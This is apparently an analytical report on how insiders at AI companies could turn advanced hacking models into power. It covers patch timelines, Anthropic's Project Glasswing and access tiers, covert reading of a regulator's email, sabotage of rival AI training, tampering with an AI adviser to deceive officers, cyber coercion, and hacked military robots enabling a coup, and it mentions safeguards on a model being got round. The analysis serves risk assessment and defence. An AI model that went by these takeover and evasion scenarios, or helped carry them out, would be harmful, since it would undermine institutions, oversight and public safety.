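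For an insider, using an old public flaw draws less suspicion to an AI company than using a zero-day, because thousands of other people could have used it. Such a flaw is enough to steal a hospital's files if the hospital hasn't patched it. But it gives much less leverage to someone who wants to offer protection nobody else can provide, since anyone can already install the patch.

### Two timelines

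The following example compares a browser with an industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps. It assumes the AI company takes a week to confirm and report each flaw, which is optimistic given the backlog. The browser figures use the two-week average for a fix and the 19-day median for a release, and assume most users restart within three days. For the controller, suppose the manufacturer needs 60 days to write and test new firmware and the plant stops for maintenance twice a year. If the firmware comes out at a random time, the plant waits 91 days on average to install it.

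| Event | Browser | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Company reports it | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Fix becomes visible | Day 21 | Day 67 |
| Maker releases the fix | Day 40 | Day 67 |
| Users have installed it | Day 43 | Day 158 |
| Exposure before a visible fix | 21 days | 67 days |
| Exposure after a visible fix | 22 days | 91 days |

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix always went into the next weekly release, the browser's users would have it by day 31, and the time they are exposed after the fix becomes visible would fall from 22 days to 10. Weekly releases wouldn't help the plant, which in the worst case would install the new firmware on day 249.

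The disclosure deadline may also pass before the controller is patched. Suppose the manufacturer authorised Anthropic to search its firmware, which the policy requires for closed-source software, and Anthropic reported a critical flaw under the 2027 rules. The 30-day deadline would fall on day 37, or day 51 with the 14-day extension. The manufacturer's fix would still be at least 16 days away, and the plant might not install it for months. Anthropic could allow more time because the repair is complex, but then knowledge of the flaw would be limited to a small group for longer.

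If the insider stops the company from reporting the flaw, every step after the first row in both timelines depends on someone else finding it.

### Whether AI-written patches would help

If AI could cut the time for writing and testing a fix to one day, both fixes in the example would become visible on day 8, instead of day 21 for the browser and day 67 for the controller. This would remove most of the period in which the insider has the flaw almost to themselves. But the plant would still wait an average of 91 days to install the fix, because its maintenance schedule wouldn't change.

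AI can already speed up patching where people control the code. In May, Anthropic said that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Over the following months, open-source maintainers patched about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. A company can approve a change to its own program immediately, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

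The quality of such patches is less certain. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two models, Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, to fix six serious flaws in software such as Chrome and Linux. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often closed only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

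The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing recent flaws whose official fixes were complex, so simpler flaws would probably produce better results. The two models did much of the grading, and people reviewed cases where the models' grades differed. Anthropic has developed methods for AI agents to check their own fixes. Mierczuk and colleagues let the models test and revise their patches in some runs, but still concluded that skilled engineers need to supervise the work.

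An incomplete patch can be worse than a slow one, because it shows outsiders where the flaw is and the software's maker may record the problem as solved. An insider whose model studied the original flaw would be well placed to notice a way in that the patch missed, and could keep using it after every hospital had installed the update.

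## Defensive use and the choice of whom to protect first

An insider at an AI company can no longer exploit a software flaw once someone fixes it, and software makers can search their own code with the same kind of model that the insider would use to attack it. If they get the model months before criminals have anything similar, they can fix many flaws that nobody has attacked yet. This is the strongest reply to the worry about insiders, because an AI company that shares its best hacking model gives up part of its lead.

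Defenders can also see more than most attackers. A company can let a model read all its code, settings and logs, while an attacker usually has to work from outside (冷眸, 2026, *会自己找漏洞的AI已经来了*, on the Chinese news site ifeng).

Defenders also do not have to fix every flaw. Suppose an exploit chain has four steps, and the attacker has three interchangeable flaws for each step. If defenders fix 60% of all the flaws at random, each step still has a 78% chance of working (1 − 0.6^3), and the whole chain has a 38% chance. If they fix 90%, the whole chain has about a 0.5% chance.

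### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, has been the main trial of this idea. When the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it named eleven partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, the full $100 million would give each $2 million in credits, enough for about 100 searches like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw.

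By late May, according to Anthropic, most partners had each used Mythos Preview to find hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and together the partners had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

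On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

By October the totals were much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more. People or models had rated over 33,000 of them as high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey.

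These totals count flaws found, but security depends more on how many are fixed. Mozilla fixed its 271, but open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The controlled tests suggest he was too dismissive, although they show that Mythos has a much bigger lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

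Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that the project hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That fits the finding that the number of zero-days attackers used against Glasswing partners' products hadn't changed. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term, because defenders can't patch fast enough.

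### Three tiers of access

On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work because attackers could use the same help. Defenders therefore have to apply for access, and the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* depend on the work they want to do.

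| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

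All three tiers include Mythos models and prohibit extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. An organisation seeking Red Team access must confirm that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use. An in-house team must have permission for each test from someone with authority over the target. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

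Anthropic has also tried to reach defenders who might never apply. In August it offered Mythos 5 through security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October Anthropic began sending engineers to help protect the equipment that runs power grids, water systems and transport.

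The rules for the tiers apply to customers. They don't limit what Anthropic's own staff can do.

### OpenAI's programme and "The Defender's Window"

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets approved teams use a model named GPT-Daybreak-Blue to investigate intrusions, analyse malware and improve their alarms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the reasoning in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind. The "window" is the time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers routinely have models with similar capabilities.

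Brockman tried this on his own website, which was simple and which he expected to have few weaknesses. In about 15 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems, including settings that let other people forge emails from him. He thought many were probably harmless alone, but could imagine an attacker combining them with other flaws. The model then spent about an hour fixing the problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model, so anyone could have done the same without OpenAI's approval. This makes a developer's control over its best model less important for ordinary security. However, a personal website is a much easier case than a bank, which has to make sure that a changed setting doesn't stop payments.

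Brockman also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he thinks they could help with formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. A proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't would rule out a class of flaws, including ones that only a future model could find, so it would be the best protection against an insider with a newer model. But a proof covers only the properties someone specified, and banks and hospitals run a lot of old code that nobody has formally verified.

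In the same essay, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability before the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks before he wrote the essay. The company gave the team's work to other teams, and there is no evidence that the reorganisation caused the mistake. A developer that underestimates its model may give defenders access too late, and people outside the company cannot easily correct its estimate.

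According to 冷眸, OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest training runs of that kind were still on hold. A pause like this helps defenders because it gives them more time to use the models they already have and keeps the company's staff from getting a stronger one in the meantime.

### Tests on US government systems

In June 2026, the public learned that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in classified US government systems. Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together as part of Project Glasswing. An anonymous official said the model found some vulnerabilities within hours.

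Senator Mark Warner had described the tests more dramatically at a hearing on 11 June. He said, citing General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official told Finley that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific and Warner was passing on what someone else had told him. It still suggests that a government can't assume its secret systems are free of flaws that Mythos could find. An outsider would also have to reach those systems, which is much harder than reaching a public website. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public doesn't know how many flaws there were or whether Anthropic's staff saw them.

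The NSA has also tested Microsoft's software with Mythos, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The testing could protect the many government offices that use Windows. But the agency also spies on other countries, and could keep a Windows flaw secret and use it for spying. eWeek said it was unclear whether any part of the US government had used Mythos for attacks. Once an intelligence agency has the model, the developer may have little control over which flaws get fixed.

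### Particular flaws and the ability to find more

Patching a flaw can make it useless to anyone who has been keeping it secret for their own use. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that in July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers patched it before anyone used it.

Patching known flaws doesn't take away anyone's ability to find new ones. How much this matters depends on how many flaws are left. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, described two possibilities to Platformer. In the optimistic one, there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws", and defenders can eventually empty it. In the pessimistic one, each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. Mozilla is optimistic and has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according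 to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

Suppose a bank gets access to a model five months before the public gets a similar one. The model can find 50 flaws in the bank's software, and the bank fixes 40% of the remaining ones each month. When the public gets its model, about 4 flaws are left (50 × 0.6^5). If the bank fixes only 20% a month, about 16 are left. If the developer's staff by then have a newer model that can find another 50, an insider can find about 54 flaws in the faster bank's software, while a criminal with the public model can find about 4.

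Early access works much better against criminals than against insiders at the developer. To protect the bank from an insider, the developer would have to share each new model soon after its own staff start using it. Anthropic says the three tiers will include new models as they come out, but the research model behind the October exploit chains was still unreleased.

Many serious flaws can remain in software even after its developer has a model to search for them. Google had been able to search Chrome with Mythos Preview since April, yet by October Anthropic still had 62 serious flaws in it to report. Some of these flaws may have been in new code. But Google, one of the best-equipped defenders in the world, might not have known about them without Anthropic's report.

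### Selective protection

Anthropic helped Google by reporting the flaws it found in Chrome, but it also chose which program to search and when to tell Google. Selective protection means deciding who learns of flaws first, who gets the model, and on what terms. A developer can't avoid some of these decisions, because it can't check every program or approve every applicant on the same day. The danger is that someone inside the company could make these decisions for private reasons.

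JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named as a launch partner in April. A rival bank outside the programme benefited when Microsoft or Google fixed shared software, but it couldn't use Mythos to search its own payment systems for flaws. A Windows update doesn't fix flaws in programs that the bank wrote itself.

The rival could still have used public models, which would probably have found many of the same flaws. Since October it has also been able to apply for the Defense tier, and may get an answer in two days. Its disadvantage therefore lasted about six months, and nothing suggests that Anthropic intended it. Choosing organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is a defensible rule, and it favours very large banks.

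However, that rule can leave the weakest organisations waiting longest. A town hospital may have only two people looking after its computers, but an attack on it won't affect 100 million people. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws on research about such "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and little money. They face attackers with better tools, but can't easily use AI defences even if someone offers them.

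Anthropic generally keeps data on how members use the models to watch for misuse. If a bank uses a model to search its own systems for flaws, those records could show an insider at Anthropic where the unfixed flaws are. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, which would protect the bank better than a promise that nobody will look at it.

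A foreign government has a further problem, because it depends on the US government as well as the developer. For a while, access seemed to be widening. The *Financial Times* reported in June that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But on 12 June, ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, the US Commerce Department issued the licence order on foreign users that led the company to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone. (Fable is a more limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released widely.)

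Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos. On 1 July Anthropic restored international access to Fable, with tighter safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the US government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might turn off overnight.

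A government in that position can negotiate a guarantee of access, run open-weight models itself, or share the cost of an alternative with its neighbours. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny even its allies GPS in a crisis. But an alternative to Mythos would need replacing every few months to keep up, which few countries could afford.

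The third case is a government in dispute with the developer, where the record is partly reassuring. Before April 2026, Anthropic refused to change its Pentagon contract to permit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer reported that the US government then tried to declare the company a supply chain risk, and that a judge blocked the move while the case continued. Despite the dispute, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, offered to help evaluate the model, and later tested classified systems with the intelligence agencies.

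In this dispute the government had more power than the company. It ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign customers, and Anthropic complied even though it thought the order unwarranted. A small country would have much less power over an American developer. It might depend on the developer to find security flaws in its tax system, but it would have no authority over the company's other customers and no way to make the company answer a request.

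Anthropic's good conduct is also only one example. The company had strong reasons to cooperate with the US government, which had the power to damage its business. A chief executive who cared less about the business, or who expected the government to lose, might behave differently.

### Who should decide

The case for restriction is strongest just after a developer builds a new model. In May, Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos. Releasing one to everyone would have let criminals write exploits in hours, while hospitals took weeks to install patches. Fable's case supports this. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that the June order came after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed its hacking abilities. If a cautious release can fail like that, an open one would have been worse.

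Critics of restriction also have a strong case, because nobody elected the people who choose which organisations get Mythos Preview, and the programme reaches very few of those that need it. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

The Associated Press (2026) described a letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives asked the US government to lift its June order, which had further tightened access to the Mythos models. They called the models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and argued that taking the models away could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

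If the letter is right, a bank that Anthropic turns away can go to another developer, so no single company has much power over it. But *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have also given the US government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. A foreign bank could therefore apply to several companies and still need US government permission.

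The argument for restriction also weakens as a model ages. When GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview in September, criminals could download a similar model, so keeping Mythos Preview from a hospital no longer protected much. A developer could reasonably restrict each model for its first few months and then make access much easier, but it would face the same choice with the next one.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it turned down. This arrangement would make it harder for one executive to favour a friend's bank or punish a government. But to stop an insider from quietly using a newer model, the body would also need to see what the developer's staff were doing before the model's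 release.

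## Turning access to computers into power over institutions

An insider with a strong hacking model may control some of a regulator's computers, undetected, through flaws they found and can still exploit. Officials still make the regulator's decisions, so to gain power over the institution, the insider has to influence those decisions or make them irrelevant.

Someone with this kind of access can read what the institution keeps private, secretly change its records or software, stop its systems from working, or take over machines that can use force, such as armed drones. Each of these uses requires more than an exploit.

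| Use of access | Example | What it needs besides an exploit | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reading | A regulator's emails | Access that lasts, a way to copy data out, time to read it | Someone notices, or the institution replaces its systems |
| Covert alteration | Payment records, a rival's code, an AI model | Detailed knowledge of the system and of who checks it | Audits, tests, comparison with backups |
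| Disruption | Stopping card payments | A way to reach the backup systems too, good timing | Staff restore the service |
| Seizure of machines that use force | Armed drones | Machines that work without human crews, control of their communications | Soldiers disconnect or destroy them, or other forces step in |

An attack can have many requirements besides access to a computer. ALSSA, a US military centre that publishes guidance for several services, discusses a proposal to injure an enemy by overheating their phone's battery. The attackers would have to know the phone's make and model, already have access to its software, know when the enemy was holding it close, and know of a physical weakness they could trigger. A better hacking model would help them get access, but they would still need to find out where the phone was.

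### Reading a regulator's messages for a year

Of the ways to turn access into power, secretly reading messages requires the least, because the victim doesn't have to believe, fear or obey anyone. For example, while a regulator spends a year deciding how often outside auditors must inspect AI companies' internal models, an executive at one of these companies could use an unreleased model to get into the email accounts of 50 officials.

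Gaining access may be easier than keeping and using it. Over a year, officials change passwords, replace laptops and install updates, so the executive needs more than one way back in. The model also has to copy the messages out without setting off an alarm.

Someone then has to read the messages. If 50 officials each send and receive a total of 40 messages a day over 250 working days, that makes 500,000 messages. A person who read one a minute for eight hours each working day would need more than four years. An intelligence agency would give the job to a team of analysts, but the executive can't recruit a team without risking a leak. A language model can sort the messages instead and write the executive a short summary every morning.

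If the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing the intrusion each month, the executive has a 54% chance of going unnoticed for a year (0.95^12). If the monthly chance is 10%, this falls to 28%. Both monthly figures are guesses. Even if the regulator shuts the executive out in October, the executive still knows what they read before then.

By spring, the executive has learned that the officials want an inspection every three months but would accept one a year, and that their lawyers doubt the law allows quarterly inspections. The company's public submission focuses on that legal doubt, and its lobbyists visit the two officials who are still undecided. In December the regulator announces annual inspections. Outsiders assume it weighed the arguments and compromised.

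The regulator might have reached the same decision anyway, and the executive probably couldn't have made it drop inspections altogether. Secret knowledge mostly helps people use influence they already have, so an executive with lawyers and lobbyists would gain more from it than an engineer would. The executive also has to be careful, because if the company's submission answered an objection that officials had raised only in private, somebody might wonder how the company knew about it.

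Some scholars think hacking mainly offers this kind of quiet advantage. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* argues that states mostly use cyber operations to shift the balance of power between them, and that researchers have focused too much on coercion and war. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) describes a related school, cyber persistence theory, which holds that cyberspace rewards exploitation rather than coercion. Stix and colleagues allow that a company's hidden power could disrupt democratic institutions gradually as well as abruptly.

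### Altering records, code and AI systems

Secretly changing data is harder than secretly reading it, because the change has to go unnoticed when other people check the data. If a bank's records stop matching those of the banks it trades with, its staff will investigate.

Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, went unrecognised for a while partly because some centrifuges, up to 10% by some estimates, would have failed in normal operation. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) points out that, besides an exploit, Stuxnet required detailed intelligence about the Siemens equipment that controlled the centrifuges and about how Iran enriched uranium.

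An insider at an AI company already has this sort of knowledge about one kind of target, other AI companies. Forethought mentions that the leading developer could extend its lead by sabotaging rivals. Training an AI model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so if an intruder added an error that made a rival's models slightly worse, the rival's engineers might blame bad luck. Sabotage that slowed a rival's progress by 20% for a year would put it another 2.4 months behind, which is about half the time it took for a public model to come close to Mythos Preview.

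However, a leading rival developer is also one of the hardest targets. Its engineers can test changes on small models first, and they keep old versions of their code, so they can work out when the results got worse. The rival may also have a hacking model about as good as the insider's, and can use it to look for how the insider got in.

It may be easier to alter an AI system that other people rely on for advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military uses the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other officers don't resist, because each believes the rest have accepted the coup.

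In a less dramatic version, a ministry might use an AI assistant to summarise policy options, and an insider at the assistant's developer could make it leave out any option that would hurt the company. The insider wouldn't have to hack the ministry, but would have to get the change past their own colleagues. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent AI system, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. It expected better AI to remove both obstacles. Tampering with the assistant's written instructions would take less skill, but an administrator could find the change by reading them.

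Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the ministry gave the same question to two unrelated assistants, an official who compared the answers would see that one had left something out.

### Why threats are hard to make credible

Leverage through threats works differently because the victim has to know about the danger. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) sets out four requirements for successful coercion: the target has to understand the threat, believe it, expect resistance to be worse for it than giving in, and trust that the harm won't come if it complies.

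The requirement researchers discuss most is that the target must believe the threat. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off another country's mobile phones at will. The country's leaders may suspect a bluff, so the foreign power has to offer proof, but the proof helps them find and fix the flaw. Good Authority makes the same point about a threat to take down the New York Stock Exchange, since information that would convince the exchange would also help it stop the attack.

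Most weapons still work after other countries learn about them. When the United States revealed in the 1990s that it had aircraft that radar could hardly detect, other countries couldn't quickly develop a defence, so the aircraft remained useful both for threats and for war. Gartzke calls hacking abilities, by contrast, "use and lose" capabilities.

The attacker can't solve the problem by withholding proof, because a target that gives in to unverified threats will attract many false ones, as Gartzke also argued in Lawfare.

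Then the attacker has to decide whether to reveal who they are. Gartzke points out that the victim of an anonymous attack has nobody to surrender to. Someone who had nothing to do with the attack could send demands of their own, and the victim couldn't tell whose to meet. The attacker can solve this by signing the threat, but then the police know whom to arrest. Unlike the government of North Korea, an executive in California probably can't accept being identified, because extortion is a serious crime.

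Criminals make money from anonymous threats. A ransomware gang encrypts a hospital's files and then offers to sell the hospital the key. The gang doesn't need to keep a flaw secret, because the damage is already done, and the hospital can settle the matter with one payment. Political demands are harder to settle, because a government can repeal a law, secure its computers, and then pass the law again.

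Stolen secrets also avoid the problem of proof. A blackmailer can show the victim one email and keep the rest, and patching the server doesn't bring back emails already copied. Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, argued from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, that hackers can coerce an organisation by imposing costs on it and destabilising its leadership. The executive who read the regulator's emails could try blackmail too, but the regulator would then know about the break-in, and the executive would lose access that might have stayed useful for years.

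### How often cyber coercion has worked

The best-known figures on cyber operations between rival states come from Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. Their 2018 book covers 192 episodes and counts 5.7% as having changed the target's behaviour, according to a critical review, Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*. In a later Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which 11 (4%) produced even a temporary political concession. Since 5.7% of 192 is also about 11, the additional 80 operations don't seem to have added any successes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* also puts the success rate below 5%.

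The 11 successes offer little encouragement to an insider. Most were counterespionage operations by the United States, usually against China or Russia, that lasted several years. All 11 also involved other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so no operation won a concession through hacking alone. Valeriano (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*, drew the same conclusion about successful coercion in general. A few people at an AI company cannot impose sanctions and have no army.

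These rates probably understate how often coercion works when someone tries it. Most of the 272 operations were espionage or limited disruption, and many of those weren't meant to force a concession. The data also leave out secret successes. Neuman and Poznansky note that a government can give in to a private threat and explain its change of policy however it likes, so researchers may never hear of it. Coercion by other means often fails too. The reviewer in Comment Central mentions a 7% success rate from research on terrorism, but considers such studies controversial.

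Studies of recent wars also suggest that cyberattacks have little effect on the fighting. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) analysed the conflict in Ukraine, one of the first in which both sides made extensive use of cyberattacks, and found that the attacks didn't noticeably change how either side fought. In Syria, the timing of cyberattacks was unrelated to the fighting on the ground. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* found that cyberattacks had little effect on the battlefield in the later wars between Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Hamas, and Israel and Iran, even though some of these countries are among the world's most capable at hacking.

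### What changes when skilled labour is cheap

Most of this research describes a time when skilled people had to find every flaw and plan every attack. AI could do much of that work, so some of the findings may stop being true.

Neuman and Poznansky proposed a way around the problem of proof in 2016. The attacker privately tells the victim about one zero-day, which the victim can then fix, but the victim now has reason to believe that the attacker has others like it. Giving up something so valuable also shows that the attacker is serious, and the choice of flaw shows how much the attacker cares about the dispute.

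AI makes giving away a flaw stronger evidence that an insider has many more, but weaker evidence that the insider would attack. OpenAI's model confirmed flaws in Linux for about $1,270 each, so an insider with a similar model could give away ten at little expense. Neuman and Poznansky also warned that revealing one flaw can make others useless if they rely on the same way in, and a victim can now have an AI model search the surrounding code within hours.

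Speed may also matter. Hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble responding to events on the battlefield, according to *Invisible Digital Front*. A model that writes exploits in hours could help them keep up, if they already had access to the right networks.

Gartzke's other main argument is that the damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary. In a version for the Belfer Center, Gartzke describes a country that restores its electricity after an attack and then tries to retaliate. An attacker with a large store of exploits could cut the electricity again, although AI also helps defenders repair their systems faster.

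The remaining obstacles don't depend on labour. AI can't make a government keep a promise or make an anonymous attacker trustworthy, and it may not make people more willing to give in. Wilde concludes in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* that years of Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure backfired by rallying people against Russia. Neuman and Poznansky are more optimistic about cyber coercion than most, but they still expect it to win only minor concessions, and they write that the United States wouldn't give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

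The record also contains few, if any, attacks on the scale that a very large lead might allow. War on the Rocks cites the security expert Jason Healey on SolarWinds, a hack in which spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. Healey suggested that if a similar hack during the Ukraine crisis had wiped every affected machine, instead of stealing data from some of them, the shock might have made the United States back down. Nobody has tried this, so the low success rates in the record can't rule out that it would work.

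### Threatening a payment network

Suppose three employees of an AI company send an anonymous message to the operator of a country's main payment network. They threaten to shut the network down unless parliament drops a planned law on AI. As proof, they describe one real flaw and say, truthfully, that they have 20 other ways in.

The operator confirms the flaw that afternoon, fixes it, calls the police and asks several AI companies to help it look for more. The proof also helps the police narrow the list of suspects, because few organisations could have found such a difficult flaw. If the three employees used their employer's model, the company can search its transcripts for that flaw and may find out whose account it came from.

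Parliament doesn't drop the law, so the group attacks. Payments stop for two days while staff restore the network. Suppose each attack uses up one of the 20 ways in, and the investigation that follows closes 30% of the rest. About 13 are left after the first attack, then about 9, 5, 3 and 1 after the next four. The group can therefore attack six times, not 20, and the network is down for 12 days in total.

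The group could last longer if it kept using the model to find new ways into computers. If it found six between each attack and the next, its supply would settle at about 18 and the attacks could go on indefinitely. But it would have to run these searches while its employer was looking for that kind of activity.

Twelve days without card payments would do real harm, especially to small shops and people with no cash, but most payments would only be delayed. Members of parliament would know that giving in would invite more threats, and that they could pass the law again later. Probably the police would catch the group or the group would give up, and the law would pass. If the group had asked for $10 million instead, the operator might have paid.

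An executive who wanted leverage over the same network could do better by delaying its access to the company's defensive tools, which requires no attack or explicit threat.

### Taking over military AI

Gartzke argues that cyberattacks achieve little without force to follow them up. Attackers who could take over weapons by hacking them would have that force. In Forethought's scenario, a government has taken control of AI development, and its military has replaced many soldiers with robots. Only the president and a few officials can use the most advanced hacking AI. When the legislature opposes the president, the president breaks into many of the military's systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

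Forethought gives two reasons why many break-ins might succeed at once. A group with a very large lead could find flaws in many different systems. The systems might also share flaws, because a single AI project could end up designing most of them and reusing the same software.

Attackers are much more likely to get into all of a military's systems if those systems share software. Suppose the military has ten types of robot, and the attackers have a 50% chance of having a working exploit chain for any given piece of software. If all ten types run the same software, the attackers have a 50% chance of getting into every type. If each type runs its own software, and the chances are independent, that falls to about 0.1% (0.5^10).

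The attackers wouldn't need to control every robot. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, everyone starts to act as if it were true. Davidson thinks that control of 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

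The main reply is that armies still consist mostly of people. Forethought agreed in 2025 that military systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for a coup by hacking. Even a drone that can fly itself needs people to refuel, arm and repair it, and they can refuse. Davidson doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons, and gives two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and several companies supply each military, so the companies would have to conspire.

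Buying from several suppliers protects a military only if their products are actually different. Two drones from competing companies may run the same operating system, and one flaw in it could affect both.

Isolated networks also help, since an attacker can't send commands to a machine with no outside connection. But isolated machines still need updates, which somebody has to bring in. An outside group might reach these machines through an accomplice in the military, since even classified US systems have had flaws that Mythos could find.

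The military could also recover by cutting off the hacked machines and reinstalling their software. This works well after an attack on a payment network, where a week's delay is tolerable, but less well against a coup, because the rest of the army might accept the new government within a day.

But the rest of the army might not accept it. In Forethought's scenario the hacker is a president, whom soldiers are used to obeying. If an AI company's chief executive took over the same robots, soldiers would see machines out of control and a businessperson claiming to be in charge. They would have much less reason to think everyone else had changed sides. The executive would probably need a general or a politician as an ally, and that person could refuse or report the plan.

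Holding on to power takes even more people. Davidson mentions an unpopular military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because the country couldn't function without the cooperation of the rest of society. Hacking alone wouldn't remove that obstacle, though AI that could do most people's jobs might.

### What is feasible with the models of 2026

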